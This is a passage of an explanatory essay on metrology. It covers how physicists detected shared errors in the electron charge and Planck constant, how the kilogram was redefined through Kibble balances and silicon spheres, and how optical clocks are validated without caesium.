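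Physicists more often answer the objection by measuring the same quantity in ways that rest on different physics. Isaac's main example is the Avogadro constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin obtained it from Brownian motion, the random jiggling of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron by watching charged oil drops move through air, then divided the charge of a mole of electrons by that value. Brownian motion was Perrin's evidence, but for Millikan it was only a source of noise. Other physicists used the radiation from hot bodies and the blue of the sky, and the different methods gave similar results.

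It would be a strange coincidence if all three methods had been wrong by the same amount. Suppose an undetected error could put each method anywhere from 10% too low to 10% too high, with every value equally likely. If the errors are independent, the chance that the second method lands within one percentage point of the first is at most one in ten, and the chance that the second and third both do is at most one in a hundred. But if a single mistake affects all three methods equally, they will agree every time.

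Isaac takes such convergence as evidence of a stable feature of the world, against Chang's view that coherence is all we can achieve. He adds that numerical results are hard to bring into agreement by redefinition. Biologists who find that guinea pigs fit badly among the rodents can redefine the category, but nobody can change the difference between 6.0 and 6.6 that way. This argument does not apply to test answers that are categories, such as the diagnoses in an answer key. Isaac also concedes that the methods for measuring the Avogadro constant all assume that matter consists of particles, so their agreement supports the number but cannot independently test that assumption.

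In 1929 the American physicist Raymond Birge collected the best measurements of the physical constants and worked out a recommended value for each. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) examines two of these constants, including the speed of light. Two different methods gave Birge results that agreed: 299,796 ± 4 km/s from a rotating mirror and 299,790 ± 10 km/s from a comparison of electrical units. A third result, 299,700 ± 30 km/s from waves along copper wires, disagreed with both, and he discarded it because he doubted the theory behind it. The modern value, 299,792.458 km/s, falls within the margins of the two results that agreed.

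Birge combined results from six methods of measuring the Planck constant, which links the energy of light to its frequency. The methods used atomic spectra, ionisation, X-rays, the photoelectric effect and two laws of heat radiation. All six agreed well, and their weighted average was 6.547 ± 0.008, in units of 10⁻²⁷ erg-seconds. The modern value is 6.626, which differs from Birge's average by about ten times his stated margin of error.

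The six calculations used different methods, but all of them relied on the charge of the electron. According to the data in *Measurements of the electron charge over time (2021)*, Birge's figure for the charge was 0.7% too low. In the method based on spectra, the Planck constant varies as the charge to the power of 5/3, so a 0.7% error in the charge produces an error of almost 1.2% in the constant. Correcting the charge alone moves that method's result from 6.547 to 6.623, which removes nearly all of its error.

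In the ionisation method, the Planck constant is proportional to the charge, so the same mistake lowered the result by only 0.7%. The faulty charge should therefore have made the two results differ by about 0.03. With uncertainties of 0.011 and 0.015, that difference was hard to tell from ordinary scatter. More precise measurements would have exposed the mistake, much as turning a plate reveals a saddle shape. A shared error goes undetected only if it shifts all the results nearly equally, or by less than their uncertainties.

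Birge knew that all six methods depended on the charge, and he allowed for its stated uncertainty in his own, but that stated uncertainty was far too small. *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the mistake to Millikan's work. His final value for the charge, from 1917, was 4.774 ± 0.002 in the electrical units of the time. To get it, he needed the viscosity of air, which determines how fast an oil drop falls. He relied almost entirely on a viscosity measurement by one of his students, so all six methods of measuring the Planck constant depended partly on that measurement. The student had made a subtle experimental error.

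In the 1930s physicists measured the electron's charge by a method that did not involve air. They used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal, calculated the Avogadro constant from it, and divided the charge of a mole of electrons by the result. This gave 4.8021 ± 0.0009, which differs from Millikan's value by about 13 times the combined uncertainty. The conflict led physicists to an error in Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air. When they corrected that figure in his old data, the two methods agreed. Physicists were able to find the error without a better standard of charge because the second method did not share it and was precise enough to make the conflict unmistakable.

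X-ray measurements could also be wrong, however. In modern units, Millikan's value was 1.592 and the correct one is 1.602. *Measurements of the electron charge over time* lists a 1928 X-ray measurement of 1.5924 ± 0.0023, almost the same as Millikan's. The physicist Richard Feynman later said that Millikan's value was corrected slowly because experimenters looked harder for mistakes when their results were far from his than when they were close. The data only modestly support this explanation. Only two measurements made without oil drops look suspiciously low, and the uncertainty of one of them includes the modern value. By 1931 an X-ray result had reached 1.603. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it would create a shared error even between experiments that relied on different physics. Laboratories can guard against it by committing to their results before they see anyone else's.

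Millikan was not unusual in claiming too small an uncertainty. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, first published in 1986) examined how well physicists had judged their own errors. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside ranges that should have excluded only 2%. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the median share outside the ranges was 14% and the highest was 57%.

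At a 1970 conference, physicists argued about what to do when good measurements of a physical constant disagreed. According to Grégis, Peter Bender wanted the people who compile the constants to widen their uncertainties in such cases, so that the published range would be more likely to contain the true value. Barry Taylor thought the recommended values were the least important product of the work. He cared more about the critical review behind them and about giving other physicists a definite claim to prove wrong.

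The electron charge gives some support to both. If Millikan had stated an uncertainty of 0.03, the X-ray value would have been compatible with his, and physicists would have had much less reason to recheck the viscosity of air. But for well over a decade, anyone who used his result relied on a number that was wrong by about 14 times its stated uncertainty.

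## How was the kilogram redefined without a better kilogram to check it against?

In 2017 good measurements of a physical constant again disagreed, and this time metrologists wanted to base a unit on the constant. They planned to define the kilogram through the Planck constant, h, instead of a metal cylinder. They had no better kilogram to check either definition against.

### A drift nobody could explain

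The cylinder, the International Prototype of the Kilogram, is made of platinum-iridium alloy and kept in a vault near Paris, at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). From 1889 to 2019 its mass was one kilogram by definition, even if the metal gained or lost material. BIPM compared it with its copies in 1939–46 and again in 1988–92. Many of the copies had become heavier relative to the prototype, at a rate of about 50 micrograms (µg) per century.

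The prototype's mass was one kilogram by definition, so officially the copies had gained mass. But the weighings measured only differences in mass, so the prototype could equally well have become lighter. CIPM (1993), the international committee that supervises BIPM, wrote of the "fundamental impossibility" of drawing definite conclusions about the long-term stability of the prototype and its copies. It urged laboratories to develop independent ways of monitoring them.

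In 2014 BIPM took the prototype out for the first time in over 20 years, washed about 17 µg of dirt off it and compared it with its official copies again. The copies had changed by only 1 µg on average since the previous comparison, so the drift had not continued. But the working standards BIPM used for routine calibrations had all lost mass, and the kilogram it passed on to other laboratories was off by 35 µg, though BIPM had put its uncertainty at 7 µg. For two decades BIPM had monitored the working standards by comparing them with each other, which is a poor way to detect a loss they share.

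A difference of 35 micrograms (µg) in a kilogram is 35 parts in 10⁹, which few people would notice. National laboratories' stated uncertainties for calibrating a 1 kg weight ranged from 28 to 1,850 µg (CIPM, 2015).

### Balancing a weight against a current

The Planck constant, h, is measured in joule seconds, and a joule second is a kilogram times a square metre per second. Metrologists had already defined the second using a caesium frequency and the metre using the speed of light, so fixing a number for h determines the size of the kilogram. They then need an experiment that connects h to the mass of a real object.

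One such experiment is the Kibble balance, named after the British physicist Bryan Kibble. A coil of wire hangs in a magnetic field. The operator puts a mass m on the balance and sends a current I through the coil, adjusting it until the magnetic force holds the weight up:

mg = BLI

Here g is the local acceleration due to gravity, B is the strength of the field and L is the length of the wire. B and L are very hard to measure well. The operator therefore takes the mass off and moves the same coil through the same field at a speed v, which generates a voltage U:

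U = BLv

Both equations contain BL. Solving each for BL and setting the results equal gives mg/I = U/v, or

mgv = UI

Each side is a power, about 20 milliwatts for 1 kg and a speed of 2 mm per second. If the coil needed 10 milliamps to hold the weight up, it would generate about 2 volts when it moved at that speed.

Two quantum effects bring in h. In the Josephson effect, microwaves of frequency f shining on a superconducting junction produce a voltage of nfh/2e, where n is a whole number and e is the charge of the electron. In the quantum Hall effect, a thin, very cold conductor in a strong magnetic field has a resistance of h/(ke²), where k is another whole number. The operator uses the Josephson effect to measure U, and again to measure the voltage that the current I produces across a resistor of known resistance. Dividing that second voltage by the resistance gives I, so

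UI = (n₁f₁h/2e) × (n₂f₂h/2e) ÷ (h/ke²) = n₁n₂k f₁f₂h/4

The charge of the electron, which spoiled all six of Birge's methods, cancels out. The mass then equals h times whole numbers and frequencies, divided by 4gv, and measuring g and v requires only standards of length and time.

The operator never has to know BL, but it must stay the same between the two steps, and the weighing current slightly disturbs the magnet. As *Measurement of the Planck constant* (2017) describes, NIST measured this disturbance by weighing masses of 0.5 to 2 kg, since heavier masses need larger currents. After more than 10,000 weighings, NIST's value for h had an uncertainty of 13 parts in 10⁹.

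### Counting the atoms in a sphere

The other experiment, the X-ray crystal density method, starts from a nearly perfect sphere of silicon. A silicon crystal consists of identical cubes, each containing eight atoms. If X-ray measurements give the side of a cube as a, and laser measurements give the volume of the sphere as V, the number of atoms is

N = 8V/a³

A 1 kg silicon sphere is about 93.6 mm across and the unit cell of its crystal is about 0.543 nanometres wide, so the sphere contains about 2.1 × 10²⁵ atoms. Multiplying that number by the mass of one atom gives the mass of the sphere.

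Physicists calculate the mass of a silicon atom from h. The electron's mass equals 2hR/(cα²), where c is the speed of light and R and α are constants known very precisely from experiments on atoms and electrons. Multiplying the electron's mass by the known ratio of a silicon atom's mass to an electron's gives the mass of the silicon atom. The spheres are almost entirely one isotope, silicon-28, so nearly all their atoms have the same mass.

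An error of one nanometre in the sphere's diameter would change the result by 32 µg. *On new definitions of SI base units* (2014) attributes about two thirds of the uncertainty in an early result to the sphere's shape and roughness, and another sixth to the thin layer on its surface. That layer is mostly not crystal, so laboratories must determine its mass separately.

Before 2019, laboratories ran both experiments in reverse, starting with a mass they had calibrated against the prototype and solving for h. The two methods have few sources of error in common, because only the balance depends on measuring gravity and only the sphere depends on counting atoms.

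Even so, the results took time to agree. Bettin (2013) pointed out in *Precision measurements of the Planck and Avogadro constants* that the values then available were inconsistent, so at least one experiment contained an error. According to *Progress on accurate measurement of the Planck constant* (2014), the first result from the enriched spheres was 30 parts in 10⁹ below that of Canada's Kibble balance and 53 above that of NIST's. The widest gap, 83 parts, was between the two Kibble balances, which worked on the same principle, and this suggested a fault in at least one apparatus rather than in the physics. NIST later set its result aside and built a new balance, but could only guess that the fault lay in the electronics.

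### Four conditions and a failed test

The Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities set four conditions for the redefinition (CCM, 2013). The committee, whose members are mostly national laboratories, reviewed the conditions in May 2017.

| Condition set in 2013 | Position in May 2017 |
|---|---|
| At least three independent experiments, using both methods, give consistent values of h with uncertainties of at most 5 parts in 10⁸ | The uncertainties were small enough, but the values were not consistent |
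| At least one of them has an uncertainty of at most 2 parts in 10⁸ | Met on the stated uncertainties |
| BIPM has compared the standards used in the experiments with the prototype as directly as possible | Met |
| Laboratories have validated the procedures for realizing the new kilogram and passing it on | Met, through a trial comparison between five laboratories |

The usual test of consistency is chi-squared. The analyst divides each result's distance from the average by that result's stated uncertainty, squares the answer, and adds up the squares. If the uncertainties are right, the total should be roughly one less than the number of results. A much larger total means the results scatter more widely than their stated uncertainties would explain. *Model uncertainty and reference value of the Planck constant* (2016) had already found the data inconsistent, and newer measurements did not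 resolve the inconsistency.

CCM's *Report of the 16th meeting* (2017) records the debate. Lars Nielsen, of Denmark's national laboratory, showed that if the stated uncertainties were right, the results would scatter this much by chance only 2.2% of the time. For the three independent experiments, from Canada, NIST and the international silicon project, the probability was 0.15%.

The set would have passed without the silicon project's newest result, from a new crystal made for Germany's national laboratory, PTB. But the German and Japanese laboratories trusted that result more than the project's earlier ones. The other option was to widen the uncertainties, but making the three independent experiments agree would have meant multiplying them by 2.55. That would have raised the smallest uncertainty from 9 to 23 parts in 10⁹ and broken the second condition. Nielsen concluded that the laboratories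 had met the conditions "in spirit" but had not strictly met the first two.

PTB disagreed and asked for a four-year delay. Its representative, Härtig, calculated that changes in the recommended value of h since 1998 would have moved the kilogram by 200 µg, and he feared further changes. Possolo, from NIST, reviewed the published measurements since 1979 and found some oscillation but no significant drift. PTB also worried about industry, because the experiments differed by up to 70 µg, and a laboratory calibrating a weight in the best class needs an uncertainty of no more than 83 µg, a sixth of the 500 µg class limit.

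The trial comparison had gone much better, with four of the five laboratories agreeing within one standard uncertainty. When a Dutch delegate asked why, Nielsen replied that the participants had in effect known what the results would be. Alan Steele, from Canada's laboratory, rejected this and described how rigorously his colleagues had worked. The minutes don't show who was right, but if Nielsen was, the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked and had the same flaw that Feynman suspected in measurements made after Millikan's.

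The committee went ahead. CCM (2017) omits the word "consistent" when it restates the first condition, although it acknowledges that the latest results failed the chi-squared test. It justifies the decision by saying that the value and uncertainty of h would suit "even the most demanding applications". In the debate, Steele had added that laboratories had already coped with a 35 µg correction. The timetable probably mattered too, because CIPM had chosen 20 May 2019 as the starting date before the newest results arrived.

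As a safeguard, the committee asked laboratories to issue calibrations based on an agreed average, not their own experiments, until their results differed by no more than their uncertainties could explain. NIST nevertheless told the public that all the measurements had met the agreed guidelines for consistency. CCM's document is more accurate, and it gave laboratories a reason to keep looking for the errors.

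### Choosing the number

The value of h came from CODATA's task group, which recommends values for the physical constants. It took a weighted average, mostly of recent Kibble balance and silicon results. Wood and Pachucki (2017), in *Report on the Meeting of the CODATA Task Group on Fundamental Constants*, record that this average had an uncertainty of 6 parts in 10⁹, which the group raised to 10 because the data were somewhat inconsistent. The fixed value is

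h = 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ J s

Because every experiment had started from masses traceable to the prototype, averaging their results kept the new kilogram close to the old one. In both methods the mass is proportional to h, so a value of h 100 parts in 10⁹ too high would have raised the assigned mass of every 1 kg weight by 100 µg. Wood and Pachucki explain that the group kept enough digits that the prototype would still weigh 1 kg. Changing the last digit by one shifts the kilogram by about 1.5 µg, so rounding had almost no effect.

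The redefinition moved the uncertainty from the Planck constant, h, to the prototype. Before 20 May 2019, the prototype's mass was exactly 1 kg and h was uncertain by 10 parts in 10⁹. Afterwards, h was exact and the prototype's mass was uncertain by 10 µg. Possolo had warned the committee that the uncertainty in h would not "evaporate" when they fixed its value.

CCM (2019) told laboratories to add the 10 µg to their uncertainty budgets. Laboratories publish their capabilities as ranges of two standard uncertainties, so the best laboratory's figure in the 2015 list would have risen from 28 µg to 2√(14² + 10²), or about 34 µg. The weakest laboratory's figure, 1,850 µg, would have barely changed.

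PTB's complaint about timing was one of several criticisms. *On new definitions of SI base units* argues for an "atomic" kilogram, defined as the mass of a stated number of atoms. This is easier to explain than a definition based on h, but fixing h also improves the electrical units, because h appears in both quantum effects. After the decision, *On the revised SI* (2019) described questions about the chosen value of h as unresolved.

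The stated uncertainty of the best calibrations rose after the redefinition. Before the change, BIPM calibrated platinum-iridium standards with uncertainties of 3.5 to 7 µg, while the agreed average that laboratories use now has an uncertainty of 20 µg. The older figures, however, covered only how well BIPM knew a mass relative to the prototype, and left out any change in the prototype itself. The 2019 redefinition did not immediately make measurements more precise, but it gave laboratories a definition that cannot wear or collect dirt and that any sufficiently skilled laboratory can realize.

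### The agreed average

CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) calls the average the consensus value and explains that BIPM maintains it on its working standards. After each key comparison, BIPM and its partners update it by averaging the reference values of the three most recent comparisons, and express the result as a mass for the old prototype.

| From | Mass of the old prototype | Standard uncertainty |
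|---|---|---|
| 1889 | exactly 1 kg | none |
| 20 May 2019 | 1 kg | 10 µg |
| 1 February 2021 | 1 kg − 2 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2023 | 1 kg − 7 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2026 | 1 kg − 12 µg | 20 µg |

Under the old definition, the first row would have lasted forever.

Stock and Davidson (2026) show how the latest consensus value was calculated in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*. The comparisons of 2019, 2021 and 2024 put the prototype 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 µg below 1 kg, an average of 14.9 µg. Adopting that average would have moved the consensus value by 7.9 µg. The committee settled on 12 µg below 1 kg instead, because its rules allow it to limit each change to 5 µg so that the world's mass scale does not jump whenever a laboratory rebuilds its apparatus.

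The reference values were moving back towards the prototype while the average of three results was still moving away from it. The average lagged because the 2023 figure included the 2016 trial, and CCM (2022) noted a difference of about 30 µg between that trial and the next two comparisons. The limit on each change to the consensus value therefore happened to leave it closer to the newest result.

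The 20 µg uncertainty is also partly a choice. The average has a statistical uncertainty of only 4.7 µg, but the committee picked 20 µg as typical of a mature experiment. It stressed that the average was meant to deal with the inconsistency, not to shrink the uncertainty.

### "Stable, but not accurate"

*Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes the third comparison, in which ten institutes took part. Six used Kibble balances, China used a variant called a joule balance, and Germany, Japan and Taiwan used silicon spheres. Each determined the mass of one or two 1 kg standards with its own experiment. BIPM then weighed the standards against a platinum-iridium cylinder called A0, either directly or through other standards.

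BIPM knew each standard's mass relative to A0 to within about 1.5 µg in most cases, but relative to the Planck constant only to within 12 µg. Stock and colleagues left most of the larger uncertainty out of the comparison because, they explain, BIPM's mass unit "has to be stable, but not accurate" for comparing the experiments with each other. If A0 were 12 µg heavier than BIPM thought, every travelling standard would come out 12 µg too light, and the differences between laboratories would be unaffected. But if A0 gained 12 µg after BIPM had weighed Germany's standards and before it weighed Canada's, the two countries' results would appear to differ by 12 µg more or less than they really did.

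BIPM checked whether the cylinder A0 was stable by comparing it with A18, a stack of eight disks made of the same alloy, with roughly the same mass but 3.6 times the surface area. If both collect dirt in proportion to their surface, whenever A0 gains x, A18 gains 3.6x, and the difference between them grows by 2.6x. Over about a month in vacuum, the difference grew by 2.4 µg, which implied that A0 had gained about 0.9 µg. A later check against two other working standards agreed to within 1 µg. BIPM had detected a change in its reference without a better reference, by comparing it with an object that would change at a different rate.

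BIPM applies a similar idea over longer periods. It now uses six of its twelve working standards throughout the year, three once a year and three once every five years. If frequent use wears down the first six, BIPM can detect it by comparing them with the other six. Under the old arrangement, it had missed a 35 µg loss. Stock and Davidson estimate the instability of BIPM's mass unit between 2019 and 2025 at 5 µg, small enough to link the three comparisons.

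A reference can even drift, as long as its rate of drift is known. Canada's laboratory linked its 2024 and 2025 measurements through its old national prototype. To do this, the laboratory needed to know how fast the prototype was drifting, but not its mass.

### Closer agreement, and what was behind it

The ten laboratories' results passed the chi-squared test this time, with a total of 5.5 against a limit of 16.9. But the test applies to the results as a set, which can pass even if one of them is doubtful. Canada's result was 20.2 µg above the reference value, slightly more than twice its standard uncertainty (19.8 µg), and accounted for more than half of the chi-squared total.

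Among the most precise laboratories, Canada's and Germany's had disagreed the most. In 2021 they differed by 50 µg, with a combined uncertainty of 18 µg. In the third comparison they differed by 28 µg, with the same uncertainty. Part of the improvement came from a correction by PTB, the German laboratory, which discovered that its analysis of X-ray spectra had underestimated the oxygen on the surface of its spheres. The same error had affected PTB's earlier results. Correcting it and a small related effect added about 15 µg to PTB's result, which rose by about 28 µg in all, so nearly half of the rise came from something else.

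As Feynman might have suspected, PTB may have looked so hard for a mistake because its result disagreed with the others. But it found a specific fault in its analysis, which is far better evidence of a real correction than a mere shift towards the other results. Two years of searching did not explain why PTB's two travelling standards gave results that differed by 14 to 24 µg in all three comparisons. NIST made similar progress through detailed investigations, which cut the dark uncertainty in its budget from 24.3 to 8.8 parts in 10⁹.

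China had sent two standards, and the results for them differed by 195 µg. Neither China's laboratory nor BIPM could find the reason, though the steel cylinder might have lost mass before its first stability check. They agreed to leave the cylinder out and keep the other standard. Discarding an outlier without a known cause is normally risky, but these two standards had come from the same experiment, so their disagreement was evidence of a fault. Including the cylinder would have moved the reference value by only about 1 µg under the organisers' own formula for combining two standards.

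The ten institutes' results are not fully independent. Taiwan measured only the surface layer of its sphere and took the volume, crystal spacing and average atomic mass from PTB, which also calibrated the samples for the surface measurement. Japan and Germany both used spheres from the same earlier silicon project, and Japan reused the project's value for the crystal spacing. An error in that value would affect several of the sphere results together. It would not affect the Kibble balances, so comparing the two methods is a better safeguard than the number of participants. Taiwan's result was left out of the reference value only because Taiwan is not a full member of BIPM.

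### What a decision could not settle

In *Scientists update four key fundamental constants* (2017), Peter Mohr of NIST compared fixing the Planck constant, h, with the earlier decision to fix the speed of light, and said, "You're not going to be measuring the Planck constant anymore." Now that h is fixed, if an experiment seems to give a different value, the experimenter has to conclude that something is wrong with the apparatus or the theory behind it.

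After the redefinition, the laboratories' disagreement over h became a disagreement over mass. The German crystal had given a value of h about 29 parts in 10⁹ higher than the recommended one. With h fixed, the same fault makes the masses about 29 µg too low. In the 2019 comparison, the result from PTB, the German laboratory, was indeed 21 µg below the reference value.

Committees also decided how many micrograms the consensus value may change at a time and whose results count towards it. Laboratories still have to measure the mass of every object, including the old prototype, and keep testing the physics. The Kibble balance depends on the formulas for the two quantum effects being exact. The silicon method does not use those formulas, so the agreement between the methods supports them to within a few parts in 10⁸.

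Whether the consensus value is still needed also depends on measurements, under criteria the committee wrote in 2019. At least five experiments must agree with the reference value and with their own previous results, each with an uncertainty of 40 µg or less. Three of them must have an uncertainty of 20 µg or less, and the five must include both methods. In the third comparison, only Canada, NIST and Germany met the 20 µg limit. If agreement means lying within two standard uncertainties of the reference value, Canada's result fell outside that range by 0.4 µg.

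## How can a clock be shown to be better than the clock that defines the second?

Caesium atoms define the second, but optical clocks, which use other atoms and laser light, are about a hundred times more accurate than caesium clocks. Physicists therefore had to show that optical clocks were better than the official standard without using that standard as the reference.

### How the two kinds of clock work

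Every atomic clock tunes a wave to the frequency at which atoms of one kind switch between two states. In a caesium fountain, lasers cool a cloud of atoms almost to absolute zero and toss it upwards. The atoms pass through microwaves on the way up and again on the way down. The closer the microwaves are to the atoms' own frequency, the more atoms switch, and a feedback circuit keeps adjusting the microwaves to get the best match. One second is 9,192,631,770 cycles of these microwaves. The General Conference on Weights and Measures, the meeting of governments that decides on the SI, set that number in 1967 (BIPM, *Projets de résolution*, 2026).

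An optical clock does the same with laser light. Some hold thousands of atoms in a lattice of light, and others hold a single charged atom, or ion, in an electric field. Strontium's frequency is about 429 trillion cycles per second, nearly 47,000 times caesium's. An error of a thousandth of a cycle per second is therefore about 1 part in 10¹³ for caesium but about 2 parts in 10¹⁸ for strontium. Electronic counters are too slow to count the cycles of light directly, so physicists use a frequency comb, a laser that produces many evenly spaced frequencies, to compare one optical frequency with another or with microwaves.

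Heat, magnetic fields and the trapping light all shift an atom's frequency slightly. A clock's accuracy is how closely it matches an undisturbed atom of its own kind after correction for these shifts. In *Roadmap towards the redefinition of the SI second*, Dimarcq and Tavella put the accuracy of the best caesium fountains at 1 part in 10¹⁶ and that of the best optical clocks at about 1 part in 10¹⁸, which is about 100 times better. AIST's *1秒が変わる* (2026), a magazine article from a Japanese research institute, expresses accuracy as an error of about one second in 100 million years for caesium clocks and in tens of billions of years for optical lattice clocks.

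### Why caesium cannot settle the question

Physicists compare optical clocks with caesium clocks because they need optical frequencies in hertz. Schmidt (2026), in *An Al⁺ clock with 1.6×10⁻¹⁸ systematic uncertainty and its frequency ratios*, describes an aluminium-ion clock at the German laboratory PTB. Comparison with two caesium fountains gave its frequency as 1,121,015,393,207,859.19 Hz, with an uncertainty of 0.24 Hz, or 214 parts in 10¹⁸. The clock's own estimated uncertainty is 1.6 parts in 10¹⁸.

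If the clock were ten times worse than Schmidt believes, the total uncertainty would rise from 214.0 to √(214² + 16²), or 214.6 parts, a change too small to notice. The comparison therefore gives a good value for the frequency in hertz but provides almost no information about the quality of the clock.

### Disturbing a clock on purpose

The figure of 1.6 comes from an uncertainty budget, which has a line for each known disturbance. For example, radiation from room-temperature surroundings slows a strontium clock by about 5,000 parts in 10¹⁸. The effect grows roughly as the fourth power of the absolute temperature, so warming the surroundings by 1 °C slows the clock by about another 70 parts. To correct for this effect to within 1 part, the operator has to know the temperature to about a seventieth of a degree.

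The formula behind such a correction could be wrong, so physicists test it. In *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤3.2×10⁻¹⁸* (2025), Aeppli, Arthur-Dworschack and colleagues compared three clocks in Boulder, Colorado, based on strontium, ytterbium and an aluminium ion. They changed the conditions in one clock while the other two ran normally, and used the comparison to check the correction. For the strontium clock, they varied the temperature, the magnetic field, the strength of the trapping light and the time spent probing the atoms.

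The other two clocks only had to stay steady during these tests, as BIPM's mass unit did in the kilogram comparisons. Together with earlier work, the tests covered every known effect that shifts any of the three clocks by 10 parts in 10¹⁸ or more. But the uncertainty budget leaves out unknown effects, and nobody can vary them on purpose. Comparing clocks built by different people gives the best chance of finding one.

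### Clocks of the same kind

Two clocks that use the same atom should run at exactly the same rate once their operators have made all the corrections. *International Optical Clock Comparison Using the European Optical Fiber Network* (2026) tests this in a two-month campaign with seven optical clocks at four national institutes. PTB and NPL, the British laboratory, had independently developed clocks based on the same ytterbium ion, and the two clocks agreed within an uncertainty of 7.7 parts in 10¹⁸.

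Caesium fountains are uncertain by about 100 parts, so a pair of them could not have demonstrated such close agreement. If two optical clocks agree to within 8 parts while both seem to vary by 100 parts relative to a fountain, the variation more likely comes from the fountain.

The link between clocks used to limit how well they could be compared. According to *Coordinated international comparisons between optical clocks connected via fiber and satellite links* (2025), satellite links can add as much as 100 times the clocks' own uncertainty, whereas optical fibres can add less than the clocks do. NPL is building a second ytterbium-ion clock to compare directly with its first. Senaviratne (2026), in *Development of a Second ¹⁷¹Yb⁺ Ion Optical Clock at NPL*, describes the comparison as a rigorous test of the calculated uncertainty budgets.

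Clocks of the same kind can still share an error. If two laboratories used the same wrong value for an atom's sensitivity to heat, their clocks would be off by about the same amount and would still agree.

### Ratios between different atoms

Different atoms respond differently to the same disturbance. Heat radiation, for example, shifts an aluminium ion's frequency hundreds of times less than a strontium atom's. Physicists can use a frequency comb to measure the ratio of two such clocks' frequencies without knowing either one accurately in hertz, so caesium's uncertainty does not affect the ratio.

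However, nobody can calculate the ratio from theory to 18 digits, so other laboratories have to check a measurement by repeating it with their own clocks. The table shows four measurements of the ratio of ytterbium's frequency to strontium's, which is about 1.2075. All figures in the table are in parts in 10¹⁸.

| Measurement | Difference from Boulder's 2025 value | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
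| Boulder, 2021 | about 100 | about 7 |
| Boulder, 2025 | 0 | 3.1 |
| European fibre network | −4 | 27 |
| Wuhan–Shanghai, 2026 | −5 | 2.1 |

The two Boulder results disagree by 14 times their combined uncertainty. Aluminium's ratio to strontium changed by about as much, but its ratio to ytterbium changed by only 16 parts. Strontium appears in both of the ratios that changed most, so the cause was probably either the optical network or the strontium clock, which the group had rebuilt since 2021.

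Aeppli and colleagues noticed the discrepancy in test runs in 2024 and designed extra checks for the main campaign. They sent light from one laboratory to the other and back, and found that the network added an error well under 1 part. Because of this test and the deliberate disturbances, they think the fault more likely affected the 2021 result. Their inference is reasonable, but they did not find the cause, and correcting the 2021 result with newer atomic data slightly increased the disagreement.

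In the new data, the ratio of ytterbium to strontium still varies from day to day by about 3 parts more than the stated uncertainties explain, down from about 11 parts in 2021.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Yb/Sr optical clock comparison at 2.08×10⁻¹⁸ uncertainty over a 1350-km fiber link*, measured the same ratio between Wuhan and Shanghai. They collected 274 hours of data over 58 days and shut down and restarted the clocks several times to check that the ratio stayed the same. Their uncertainty budget, in parts in 10¹⁸, includes 1.3 for the ytterbium clock, 0.92 for the strontium clock, 0.94 for statistical noise and 0.95 for the difference in gravity. The root of the sum of squares, including two tiny contributions from the fibre and the combs, is 2.08.

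Because of gravity, a clock runs faster the higher up it is. The two sites differ in height by about 29 m, which shifts the ratio by about 3,100 parts. To correct for this, the team needed to know the height difference to within a centimetre. They also corrected for the tides, which changed the result by 0.7 parts.

Their ratio is about 5 parts below Boulder's, or 1.4 times the combined uncertainty. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the results are compatible. But Hou and colleagues write that no two independent measurements have yet confirmed a ratio at the level redefinition requires.

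### Three ratios that must multiply to one

Three clocks allow another check, called closure. For any frequencies A, B and C, the ratios A/B, B/C and C/A must multiply to one. Boulder's three measured ratios do so to within about 0.2 parts in 10¹⁸, although each has an uncertainty of 2 to 3 parts in 10¹⁸.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clocks' own errors cancel. Suppose the three clocks run fast by small fractions a, b and c. The measured ratio A/B is then too high by a − b, B/C by b − c and C/A by c − a, and these errors always add up to zero. Three clocks measured at the same time will therefore pass even if all of them are wrong. Only a fault in the links, the combs or the analysis can make them fail.

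Closure tests the clocks themselves when the ratios come from different laboratories. If another laboratory measures C/A with its own clocks, which run fast by a′ and c′, the product is off by (a − a′) + (c′ − c). It can therefore reveal a difference between the laboratories' clocks even if the laboratories aren't connected. If the Wuhan–Shanghai ratio of ytterbium to strontium replaces Boulder's, the product differs from 1 by about 5.3 parts, with an uncertainty of 3.7.

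An error that every strontium clock shares would still cancel, because c would equal c′. Closure can't reveal it, so physicists also have to test the corrections for each kind of atom.

### The three-cornered hat

Clocks fluctuate at random, and comparing two of them shows only their combined noise. With three clocks, physicists can work out how noisy each one is using a method called the three-cornered hat.

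Let s₁², s₂² and s₃² be the variances of the three clocks' noise, and let s₁₂² be the variance of the difference between clocks 1 and 2. If the noise in each clock is independent, the variances add, even though the readings are subtracted from each other:

s₁₂² = s₁² + s₂²

s₁₃² = s₁² + s₃²

s₂₃² = s₂² + s₃²

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves 2s₁², so

s₁² = (s₁₂² + s₁₃² − s₂₃²)/2

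If the pairwise variances s₁₂², s₁₃² and s₂₃² are 5, 10 and 13, clock 1 has a variance of (5 + 10 − 13)/2 = 1. The same calculation gives 4 for clock 2 and 9 for clock 3. A machinist can use this algebra to find the bulge of each of three plates, and it also works for people who rate the same items.

Physicists in Boulder used the method to show that the aluminium-ion clock was the noisiest of the three, without needing a quieter fourth clock. After an hour of averaging, its noise was about 6 parts in 10¹⁸, compared with 1.7 for the ytterbium clock and 1.4 for the strontium clock.

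The method fails when clocks share noise. Suppose clocks 1 and 2 use the same laser, and its fluctuations partly cancel when the two are compared, lowering the variance of their difference from 5 to 2. The formula now gives variances of −0.5, 2.5 and 10.5 for the three clocks. A variance cannot be negative, so the operator knows something is wrong, but the cause could also be too little data.

Weaker shared noise is more dangerous because the results look plausible. If it lowers the pairwise variance only from 5 to 4, the formula gives 0.5, 3.5 and 9.5, which makes clocks 1 and 2 appear quieter than they are and clock 3 appear noisier. Boulder's three clocks shared a reference for their lasers, so Aeppli and colleagues relied on the method only for averaging times between 100 and 5,000 seconds.

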